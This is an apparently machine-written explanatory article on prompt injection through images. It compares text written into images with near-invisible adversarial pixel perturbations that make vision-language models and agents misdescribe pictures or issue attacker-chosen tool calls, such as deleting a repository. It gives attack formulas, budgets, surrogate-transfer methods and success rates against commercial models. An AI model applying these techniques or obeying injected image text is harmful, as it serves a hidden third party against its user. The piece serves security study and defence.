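# Imperceptible perturbations and rendered text as ways to inject instructions through images: which is the realistic threat?

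## What are the two ways to attack a model through an image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and produces text or, if it has tools, commands to those tools. People show these models photographs, receipts, screenshots and scanned letters. An agent, a model that acts for a user through tools such as a browser, email or a code repository, picks up many more images that nobody has looked at, some of them from strangers. An attacker can use an image in two main ways. One is to write an instruction into the image as text (rendered-text injection). The other is to change the pixels, often by amounts too small to see, so that the model responds as the attacker wants (a perturbation).

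Suppose a user asks an agent a question about a scanned advertisement page that someone else supplied. The agent can also manage the user's code repositories, and the person who supplied the scan wants the agent to delete one. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this on a commercial model in *Repeat-After-Me*.

To attack with text, the stranger uses an image editor to add a line in the scan's top margin that calls for the deletion. The model reads that line the same way it reads the advertisement. If it treats the line as an instruction, it issues the delete command, possibly along with a correct answer to the user's question. To attack with a perturbation, the stranger runs a program that makes a small change to each pixel, testing the result on a model the stranger has a copy of, until that model responds to the scan with the delete command. The user sees the same advertisement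 as before. In both attacks, the model must produce the correct function name, repository and format, because a single misspelling can make the command fail.

### From pixels to the language model

A language model processes text as short units called tokens, so an image must be converted into something similar before the model can use it. The system often shrinks the image first. Claude models divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard models accept at most 1,568 patches. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, which would need 2,145 patches (39 columns by 55 rows). The system therefore shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels and pads the bottom edge to complete the last row. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 patches, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, so they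 take the same scan at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and by default GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels.

The remaining steps are much the same across models. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design as three components: a vision encoder that turns the patches into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model itself. The details are public for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, then averages over neighbouring patches to reduce 4,096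 representations to 256 visual tokens. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives 336 by 336 pixels and 576 tokens for LLaVA-1.5, and 448 by 448 pixels and 256 tokens for InternVL3.5. The model then joins the image's tokens to the tokens of the user's text in one sequence, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes as [ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ, t₁, …, tₘ], with the image first.

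An attack has to sit in the pixels, since neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models receive a file's metadata. It also has to survive resizing. Anthropic warns developers that shrinking an image can make its text less legible. Shrinking also blends neighbouring pixels, so it alters a perturbation computed at the original size before the encoder receives it. Perturbations are possible because the steps from patches to output are ordinary arithmetic, so someone with the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output (the gradient).

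### Why the model has no firm line between content and instruction

The language model receives the user's question and the stranger's page as one sequence, and nothing forces it to treat the first as a request and the second only as material. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to generative models combining the data and instruction channels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database handle the input as data whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because underneath they only predict the next token. Developers do put labels and delimiters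 around outside material, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how the labels fail. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role labels (user, tool output and so on) so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the models were then given text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

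Those experiments used text, and models may respond somewhat differently to pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that models get less training in following instructions that arrive as images, and so may treat writing in a picture as content. This is consistent with an earlier test in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), which put written instructions on a photograph of a tiger and asked several models what the image showed. All of them could read the writing, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4o, followed it. So an attack can fail even when the model reads the instruction. Still, a tendency to treat image text as content is much weaker protection than a parameterised query, and an attacker can try different wordings to get past it.

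### Injection and jailbreak

The advertisement case is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model reads for a user so that the model serves the attacker instead. NIST defines this as an attack by a third party, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

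In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Chen and colleagues point out that this user has already supplied the malicious aim. This makes the attack easier than one using the stranger's scan, which has to compete with the user's honest request.

Published work does not always distinguish the two. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studies what it calls typographic prompt injection. It turns 1,000 harmful requests into images of text and submits each with a typed prompt telling the model to follow the instructions in the image. Because the user is cooperating with the attack, this is a jailbreak in the sense above. The success rates help show whether models refuse harmful requests in images, but they are much less informative about what happens when a user asks an innocent question about a stranger's document.

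### Drawn or computed, visible or hidden

Both rendered text and perturbations can be easy or hard for a person to see. The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. The budget is usually written as a fraction of 255, such as 8/255.

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as text | A clear line of writing at the top of a scan | Writing so faint that it nearly matches the page |
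| Computed by optimisation | A perturbation with no budget limit, which can cover the picture in obvious noise | A perturbation within a small budget |

Faint text offers some of the stealth of a perturbation but needs no gradients, so anyone who can lower the contrast of a caption can make it. Its success depends heavily on the model. At the lowest contrast Chen and colleagues tried, it succeeded in 77% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The same researchers also tested the opposite combination, running two optimised attacks with no limit on the pixel changes. This gives the attacker more freedom to steer the model but gives up concealment.

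Some attacks combine both methods. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) lay a faint text overlay on the image and add a perturbation on top, keeping the total change within 16/255. When they left out the overlay, success at making GPT-4o describe the attacker's text fell from 81% to 66%, so what looks like a pixel attack relied partly on the overlaid text. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) start with drawn text that is hard to read, for example because it is blurred or small, and compute bounded pixel changes that make it easier for the model to read and less likely to trigger a refusal.

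### Access, goals and success rates

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST's definition is stricter and also requires knowledge of the training data. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs. Everyone has white-box access to open-weight models, but nearly everyone outside the companies that make commercial models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude has only black-box access to them.

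Black-box access varies widely. Chen and colleagues allowed themselves up to 1,600 queries to the target for each image, while someone who posts a picture online and waits for an agent to find it may never see a response. An attacker without direct access can work on a surrogate, a model they can inspect or query, and hope the result transfers, meaning it also works on the target. The idea comes from work on perturbations but also applies to text. Of the text injections that succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7, 43% also succeeded on GPT-5.5.

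What the attacker wants from the model matters at least as much as access. With a description goal, the model misreports what a picture shows, for example by captioning a photograph of a street as a beach. With a command goal, it produces a precise output or action that the attacker chose, like the deletion above. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) states the second goal formally. Write M for the model, x_p for the user's text, x_v for the image and y for the model's normal answer. The attacker looks for a change Δ_v to the image such that

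M(x_p, x_v + Δ_v) = y_t, with y_t ≠ y,

where y_t is the output the attacker wants. The user's text stays as it was. Ding and colleagues ask for more in their definition: the altered image should work whatever the user types, with no pixel changing by more than ε. That is closer to the stranger's position, since he usually cannot know what question the user will ask.

Command goals look much harder to reach with perturbations. Ding and colleagues report that earlier methods, which push the model's internal representation of one picture towards that of another, succeed more than 90% of the time at changing captions, even on closed models. But these methods give little control over exact wording. Chen and colleagues suggest the difficulty may come from the number of possible outputs. A classifier with K categories has only K possible outputs, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has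 N^L possible outputs of length L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker's 20-token command is one of 10^100 possible outputs of that length.

Attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, depends on what a study counts as success. In their tool-call tests, Chen and colleagues count an attempt only if the model calls the exact tool with the exact arguments in its native format, not if it merely states that it intends to. Ding and colleagues use another language model to rate how similar the output is to the target, and count anything above 0.3 as a success. On GPT-4o, this gave a 74% success rate for planting a sentence in a caption, though the average similarity was only 0.339. When the target was a short, fixed wrong answer, the success rate was 82% and the average similarity was 0.82, so the loose threshold seems to matter mainly for longer outputs, which include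 tool calls.

### The case for each threat

An attacker can add text to an image with an image editor and needs no knowledge of the model's internals, so the attack works on closed models. Developers cannot simply remove the model's ability to read text in images, because users rely on it to get answers from receipts and forms. The text can also spell out a full command, including the function name and arguments. Chen and colleagues obtained exact tool calls from three leading commercial models in 47% to 85% of cases. But plain written descriptions of the attacker's goal never succeeded more than 18% of the time on those models, and the attack reached high rates on the two most resistant ones only after a long automated search for better wording.

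The strongest argument for perturbations is that they are hard to detect. Someone who checks the scan before passing it to the agent sees an ordinary advertisement. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts the written text from an image, finds only the advertisement's own words, so a filter that checks that text for suspicious instructions won't find any. Ding and colleagues make this argument against visible text, which they expect both people and filters to catch. Perturbations can also be precise. Chen and colleagues report that earlier white-box attacks made known models produce exact target strings and leak private context. An attacker has white-box access whenever a product runs on an open-weight model he can identify, but against a closed model he has to rely on transfer.

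## How can a change too small to see steer a model?

With a copy of the model's weights, an attacker can treat the perturbation as an optimisation problem: of all the images that differ only slightly from the original, find the one that makes the attacker's text, such as the delete command in the advertisement example, most probable. The model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the user's prompt t, the image, and the tokens written so far. The probability of the whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, give the standard form of the problem, in which x is the original image, x̃ the altered one and ŷ the target text of m tokens:

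maximise over x̃: Σₗ₌₁…ₘ log p(ŷₗ | t, ŷ₁ … ŷₗ₋₁, x̃)

subject to |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Adding log probabilities leads to the same image as multiplying probabilities, but avoids numbers too small for a computer to represent accurately. To calculate each token's log probability, the attacker gives the model the earlier target tokens as if it had already written them, so one pass scores the entire target.

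### What fits inside the budget

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, which gives 17 options. An image of 672 by 672 pixels has 672 × 672 × 3 = 1,354,752 such values, so the budget allows about 17 to the power of 1.35 million different images, a number with more than 1.6 million digits. That is too many to search by trial and error, but a single gradient calculation shows, for every value at once, whether raising or lowering it would help the attack.

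It may still seem odd that changes of at most 8 levels in 255 could matter. The usual explanation comes from work on image classifiers by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider one unit of a network that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and η the perturbation, then

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

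The attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, so every change increases the sum. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the sum grows by εmn. With a budget of 8/255, 1.35 million values and an average weight of only 0.001, it grows by about 42. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.04 (roughly εm√n), which is why ordinary camera noise has so little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this method into a one-step attack and changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a budget of 0.007, which is less than 2/255.

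Real networks are only approximately linear, and perhaps not even that in the directions attacks follow. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an original image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above still shows how invisible changes can have a large combined effect. But a gradient calculated at the original image soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

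### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent. The textbook formula appears in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

Here xᵏ is the image after k steps, θ is the model's weights, and the attack increases L, the model's error on the correct answer y. To make the model output a particular text, an attacker replaces L with the log-probability of that text.

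In each round the attacker calculates the gradient ∇ₓ and uses only its sign to decide whether to move each value up or down by a small fixed amount α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 8, a value that began at 120 and has reached 127 would go to 129 after a step of 2, so the projection sets it to 128.

The method could get stuck on a poor solution. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, using small classifiers of digits and photographs. The runs produced different images but very similar levels of error, so one run was usually about as good as another.

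Making a vision-language model produce a specific sentence is harder, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues report that plain projected gradient descent failed to produce exact text from LLaVA. They replaced it with an optimiser that uses past gradients as well as the current one, and reformulated the problem so that no pixel could exceed the perturbation budget. On another open model, Phi-3, success rose from 71% with neither change to 96% with both. The failure on LLaVA is probably not a basic limit of the older method, because a 2023 study described below used a form of it to get exact text from a LLaVA model.

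### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

An attacker could try to optimise a string of text in the same way. But a pixel value can change by a tiny amount, while a token can only be swapped for a different one. The gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a swap.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They let two text attacks choose up to 30 tokens to make a chat model produce toxic words. On Vicuna, a model with safety training, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. To check whether the attacks failed because no suitable string existed, the researchers built test cases on a smaller model, GPT-2, for which they had already found a solution by brute force. The better attack solved only 11% of these, and 31% when it could use ten times as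 many tokens, so it often failed even when a suitable string existed. When the researchers optimised images instead, they succeeded every time.

A second advantage of pixels is that they can produce lists of numbers that match no word, whereas text can enter the language model only as the fixed lists that stand for the tokens in its vocabulary. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a typed request to answer in Spanish worked on LLaVA only 1% of the time, while a perturbation with the same aim worked 21%. They suggest that training on image descriptions had suppressed an ability of the underlying language model, and that the perturbation restored it.

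The text attacks that did badly in these comparisons came from computer searches that tend to produce gibberish. Their results are therefore little evidence about a clear instruction written into an image, which works only if the model can read it.

### What white-box attacks have achieved

That condition did not hold for some early open models. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, first tried adding text to images, but this did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT. Zhang and colleagues later found the same with three open models that could not recognise even black words on a white background. Perturbations therefore had an advantage then, but they have mostly lost it now that models read well.

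Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried to make the encoder's output for an image match the numbers for a written instruction, but this failed too because the image encoder and the language model represent things too differently. They succeeded when they instead optimised the image to make the model produce a chosen output. In their more ambitious attack, the image made the model begin the conversation by saying it would follow a certain instruction. The model then obeyed the instruction in later turns because its own statement was part of the conversation. The user could see the statement, so the attack was not hidden. The paper gives examples without success rates and sets no limit on the size of the perturbation.

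Carlini and colleagues got their 100% success rate on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter, also without a tight limit on how much the image could change. They started from random noise, though they found that the total change needed was small, and smallest for LLaVA. Their target was also easy in one respect, because they optimised only a short harmful opening and found that a model that starts a harmful reply tends to carry on by itself. The same approach doesn't work for a tool call, because nothing would lead the model to continue with the repository name the attacker wants.

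Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) were the first to vary both the budget and the goal systematically, in *Image Hijacks*. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, taking up to 12 hours on one data-centre GPU to make each image that had to force a fixed string. The table gives success rates for three goals: outputting a fixed sentence exactly, whatever the user asked; outputting an email command containing the user's own message; and answering questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

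| Budget | Fixed sentence | Email command | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

The email command is the closest of these to the stranger's delete command. The model had to reproduce a template exactly and copy the user's message into it. It had no real email tool, so the test covered only the text of the command, but a 73% success rate at 8/255 is still strong evidence that a faint perturbation can make a known model write an attacker's command. An optimised text string of 32 tokens, the length the researchers give for one image in LLaVA, never produced the command and produced the fixed sentence 13.5% of the time.

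Zhang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) tried to make the attack less conspicuous. A fixed sentence looks strange when the user has asked about a stock chart, so they optimised images to make the model give sensible answers with a chosen slant. For each image they generated 100 likely questions, wrote slanted answers with ChatGPT, and trained the perturbation on 40% of these pairs. With a perturbation size of 32/255, the share of positive answers rose from 18% to 44% on MiniGPT-4 and from 13% to 41% on LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 switched to Spanish in 80% of cases. The attack had little success with other goals, such as negative answers, which rose only from 3% to 5% on LLaVA and became less common on InstructBLIP than with no attack. A separate model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture.

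Wang and colleagues returned to exact text and report an average success rate of about 90% on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Some of those successes may be inexact matches, since they call string matching suitable for this test but also describe using GPT-4o to judge whether the target text had taken over the reply. They tested other goals at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Even at 4/255, their images succeeded at least 98% of the time in making each of the four models deny that an object was in the picture. They made DeepSeek-VL reveal personal information 71% of the time at 4/255 and more than 99% of the time at 8/255.

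More recent open models are also vulnerable. Schlarmann and Hein attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 at 8/255 with an image that has no visible effect until the user raises a certain subject, such as which phone to buy. They optimised the image to maximise the sum of two log-probabilities, one for a normal answer to the first question and one for the attacker's recommendation later on, while varying the length of the conversation in between. The attack still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns, although they had optimised over at most eight. They counted an attempt as a success only if the recommendation appeared when it should and in none of the earlier replies.

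### Why long exact text is harder to force

Suppose a perturbation gives each token of a 20-token command a 90% probability. If the model samples its output, it produces the whole command with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per token, the figure is 82%. If the model always picks the most likely token, the correct token must rank first at all 20 positions, and an early wrong token changes the context for all later ones. A change of tone is easier to produce, because thousands of different replies count as positive and the perturbation only has to make some of them more likely.

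The experiments mostly fit this. Wang and colleagues say their attack gets harder as the target text gets longer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding a specific web address to an otherwise normal answer worked only 22% to 31% of the time, well below the best results for changing the answer's language.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found a far larger gap between changing a model's answer and inserting the attacker's target. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to a clean image and one to the same image with a perturbation of up to 16/255. The perturbation changed 66.4% of the answers, but only 50 (0.756%) contained anything related to the target, and two (0.030%) contained it more or less word for word. Most of the 50 involved screenshots or documents, where a model is already likely to copy out text.

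This is only weak evidence about the best an attacker could do, because Liu and Lao optimised a separate image, which looked nothing like a photograph, rather than optimising each photograph against the model. They then used a ready-made network to convert that image into faint noise for any picture, and they acknowledge that the conversion loses some of the image's details. Still, the result shows why counting any changed answer as a success can make command goals look much easier to achieve than they are.

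In Bailey and colleagues' table, the fixed sentence was far easier to induce than the false fact. The sentence is the same whatever the user asks, so the perturbation only has to produce one output. To maintain that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model must name a Roman river in answer to one question and Roman landmarks in answer to another. The email command falls in between, as most of it is fixed but the user's message varies. So difficulty seems to depend on how much the output must adapt to the user, as well as on how long and exact it is. The stranger's delete command is fairly favourable to the attacker, since it is short and never changes.

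### Budgets that were too tight

Bailey and colleagues' attack produced the fixed sentence 94% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255, but not once in 1,000 test prompts at 2/255. Exact matching probably explains part of this drop, because a perturbation can make the right text more likely without making it the model's actual answer. The false-fact attack needed a much larger perturbation, succeeding 70% of the time at 64/255 and only 85% with no limit. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, halving the limit to 16/255 cut positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%.

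No single threshold holds across models and tasks. Liu and Lao cite a 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein in which a perturbation of 1/255 was enough to put chosen web addresses into captions. According to Bailey and colleagues, that study did not measure whether an image kept working across different user inputs, which makes the task easier. By contrast, BLIP-2, one of the models Liu and Lao tested, gave unchanged answers in all 2,205 comparisons at 16/255, even when they had used BLIP-2 to build the perturbation. They suggest several possible reasons, including its lower image resolution, but do not establish which is right.

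### What the attacker has to know

The attacker first needs the model's weights. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) needs only those of the vision encoder, which many systems take from the same public source. In the paper's example, a model describes a military tank as an ambulance. It makes sense that the encoder is enough to change a description, since it determines what the language model receives about the picture. Choosing exact words is harder, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found when they tried to imitate text at the encoder stage. Schlarmann and Hein showed that the exact weights aren't always necessary, since their images also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had attacked. Models whose weights are secret are much harder to attack, and the next section covers them.

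The attacker also needs to know how the system prepares the image. Carlini and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole chain from pixels to output, which is possible only if each step is public. Rounding matters too, because optimisation produces fractional pixel values and an image file stores whole numbers. Bailey and colleagues rounded their images before testing them. They also tested the images after adding random noise or JPEG compression, and found that perturbations with larger budgets withstood noise better. An attacker who posts an image on social media has to account for any resizing and compression by the site, as well as the processing by the model's own software.

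Researchers have done most to relax the third requirement, knowing the user's prompt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed optimising over a set of plausible questions, but in their examples the user simply asked for a description. Bailey and colleagues optimised over a public set of 52,000 instructions and tested on 1,000 others. Zhang and colleagues also tested on new questions, though always about the same picture. Wang and colleagues generally optimised for a known prompt, though in some examples the same image also worked for related questions. The main aim of *Attention Hijacking* (2026) is to produce the same answer to many different questions, but it still assumes complete knowledge of the model.

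How well this works varies greatly by model. *Semantic Router* (2025) placed one perturbation in a frame around the image or in a corner, then tested it with questions not used in training. When the user asked what was in the image, the corner version succeeded on 93% of new images with a Qwen model and 100% with an InternVL model, but on none with LLaVA.

Attacking an agent involves further unknowns, because its input usually includes the developer's system prompt, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps, and an outside attacker can see little of this. If the agent works from screenshots, the attacker may also control only part of the image. Bailey and colleagues tested that situation with a visible patch of unrestricted pixels. A patch covering 7% of the image made the model output the fixed sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. When the patch could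 appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to produce the sentence reliably, and at that size it never produced the email command.

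## Do these changes work on models whose weights are secret?

Against a closed model, an attacker has to compute the perturbation on public surrogates and hope that it transfers. Image encoders are usually enough for this, so he doesn't need a whole vision-language model. He picks an image to alter and a second image that shows what he wants the closed model to report. He then changes the first image, within the budget, until several public encoders produce similar outputs for both, and sends it to the closed model.

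Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, did this with a photograph of a panda and one of a dog. The altered photograph still looks like a panda, but three commercial models described a dog. If x is the panda, x_t the dog, δ the perturbation and f₁ … f_J the public encoders, the basic form of the problem is:

maximise over δ: Σⱼ₌₁…J cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(x_t) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

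The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Every fⱼ is public, so the attacker can solve this with the projected gradient descent described above. The formula includes neither the closed model nor the text it will write, so the attacker controls the picture's apparent meaning but not the exact words the model produces.

### Why public encoders can stand in for secret ones

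Most of these attacks use versions of CLIP, a family of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their current encoders, but those encoders presumably learned from similar web material and have to distinguish the same things, such as dogs from pandas. A change that makes several CLIP encoders mistake a panda for a dog therefore has a fair chance of working on an encoder the attacker has never seen.

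Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured how alike such encoders are. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and through the encoders of two open vision-language models, then checked whether photographs that lie close together in one encoder also lie close together in another. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

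where each row of X holds one encoder's numbers for a photograph, the same row of Y holds the other encoder's, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both tables are first centred on zero. The result is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation and scale. The public and target encoders were similar across their later layers, and some of the closest matches came before the last one. This is only indirect evidence about Claude or GPT-6, because the measurement requires access to a model's internal activity.

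In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built perturbations on one public encoder at a time and scored how well each transferred to the others. Perturbations from one CLIP encoder scored 0.53 on a CLIP encoder with different training data and 0.51 on the encoder of BLIP-2, which also learned from captioned pictures. They scored 0.13 on the largest DINOv2 encoder, which learned from pictures alone. Transfer therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether the two encoders learned the same kind of task. It was also hardest between encoders that divide an image into patches of different sizes.

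Attackers combine several surrogates because a perturbation that fools three encoders is more likely to rely on something they share than on a quirk of one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) replaced three CLIP encoders with one, and the attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

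### Making closed models misdescribe pictures

AttackVLM, a method from 2023, matches whole pictures and succeeds at most 5% of the time on the closed models in the later studies covered here. The large improvement came in 2025 with M-Attack, which matches random crops of the two pictures, and FOA-Attack, which also matches individual patches. Both passed 90% when the task was captioning and the target was GPT-4o. They do less well on newer models under stricter scoring. When Nie and colleagues retested them on GPT-5.4, M-Attack reached 29% and FOA-Attack 35%.

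Several groups have since tried to stop perturbations from fitting the surrogates too closely. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients were very unstable. It uses one random crop per step, and two crops that shared most of their pixels gave almost unrelated gradients. The encoder divides its input into fixed patches, so even a small shift of the crop changes the content of every patch and, with it, the whole gradient. Their version averages over K crops. Suppose each crop's gradient is a shared direction plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then at most

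σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

If the errors are uncorrelated, four crops cut the variance to a quarter. If ρ is 0.2, four crops cut the bound only to 0.4σ², and more crops can't bring it below 0.2σ². In the experiments, the similarity between successive gradients rose only from about zero to about 0.2, but success rates were much higher.

Yuan and colleagues filter fine detail out of the gradient, which they expect to be specific to the surrogate. Nie and colleagues match the pictures at several late layers of each encoder and penalise perturbations that work on some surrogates but fail on others. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cover parts of the picture in turn, ask a vision-language model what it shows, and concentrate the pixel changes where covering a part alters the answers most. They can use an open model for this or the target itself, which takes 121 queries per image. The guidance made the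 most difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where success fell from 70% to 19% without it.

The table gives the main results, all with a budget of 16/255. In each study, the closed model captioned both the altered picture and the target picture, and a judge model rated how similar the two captions were from 0 to 1.

| Study | Similarity needed | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
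| Nie and colleagues | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0.5 | GPT-5: 69% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 31% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 59% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0.3 | GPT-5: 97% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 60% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95% |

The figures for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy are from the version of their attack that queries the target. Without those queries, success at the lower threshold was only 4 to 6 percentage points lower, at 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini and 64% on Claude. In their paper, from October 2026, they also show GPT-5.5 describing a picture of a dog as a set of craft tools, but they give no success rate for that model. Nie and colleagues report success rates on GPT-5.5 of 64% without reasoning and 70% at high reasoning effort.

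For descriptions, scoring with a threshold of 0.3 matches human judgement quite well, though the threshold sounds lax and raising it to 0.5 cut success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than half. Three annotators checked 300 of the replies that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy collected, without knowing the judge's verdicts. They counted 77.7% as matching the target, against 79.3% for the judge, and agreed with it on 93.7% of individual replies. The researchers also uploaded 100 altered pictures through the three products' ordinary web pages and report a 92% success rate, despite whatever resizing and compression those sites apply. That is higher than the average in their main test, perhaps because of how they selected the pictures.

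### Where models resist

Smaller budgets help the defender a lot. At 8/255, Nie and colleagues had an average success rate of 47.7% on six commercial models, down from 81.4% at 16/255. For Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, the same reduction left the success rate at 82% on GPT-5 but cut it from 70% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 4/255, Zhao and colleagues succeeded at most 20% of the time on three GPT-6 models but 57% of the time on Grok 4.7. In the white-box tests described earlier, by contrast, 4/255 was often enough to force an exact sentence, so an attacker who has to rely on transfer needs a more visible change.

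Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack fell from 100% on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different judge model scored the results for the older systems, but this is unlikely to explain why the rate fell for GPT and rose for Claude. Seed 2.0 was the most resistant of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues attacked, with a 49.2% attack success rate. None of the studies establishes why some models resist better, and this is hard to investigate from outside when the encoder is undisclosed.

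Asking the model to reason for longer doesn't reliably help either. Yuan and colleagues found that the attack's success rates barely changed between the standard and thinking versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the attack corrupts the visual evidence before reasoning starts. When shown Zhao and colleagues' pictures, GPT-o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area and called it uncertain, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

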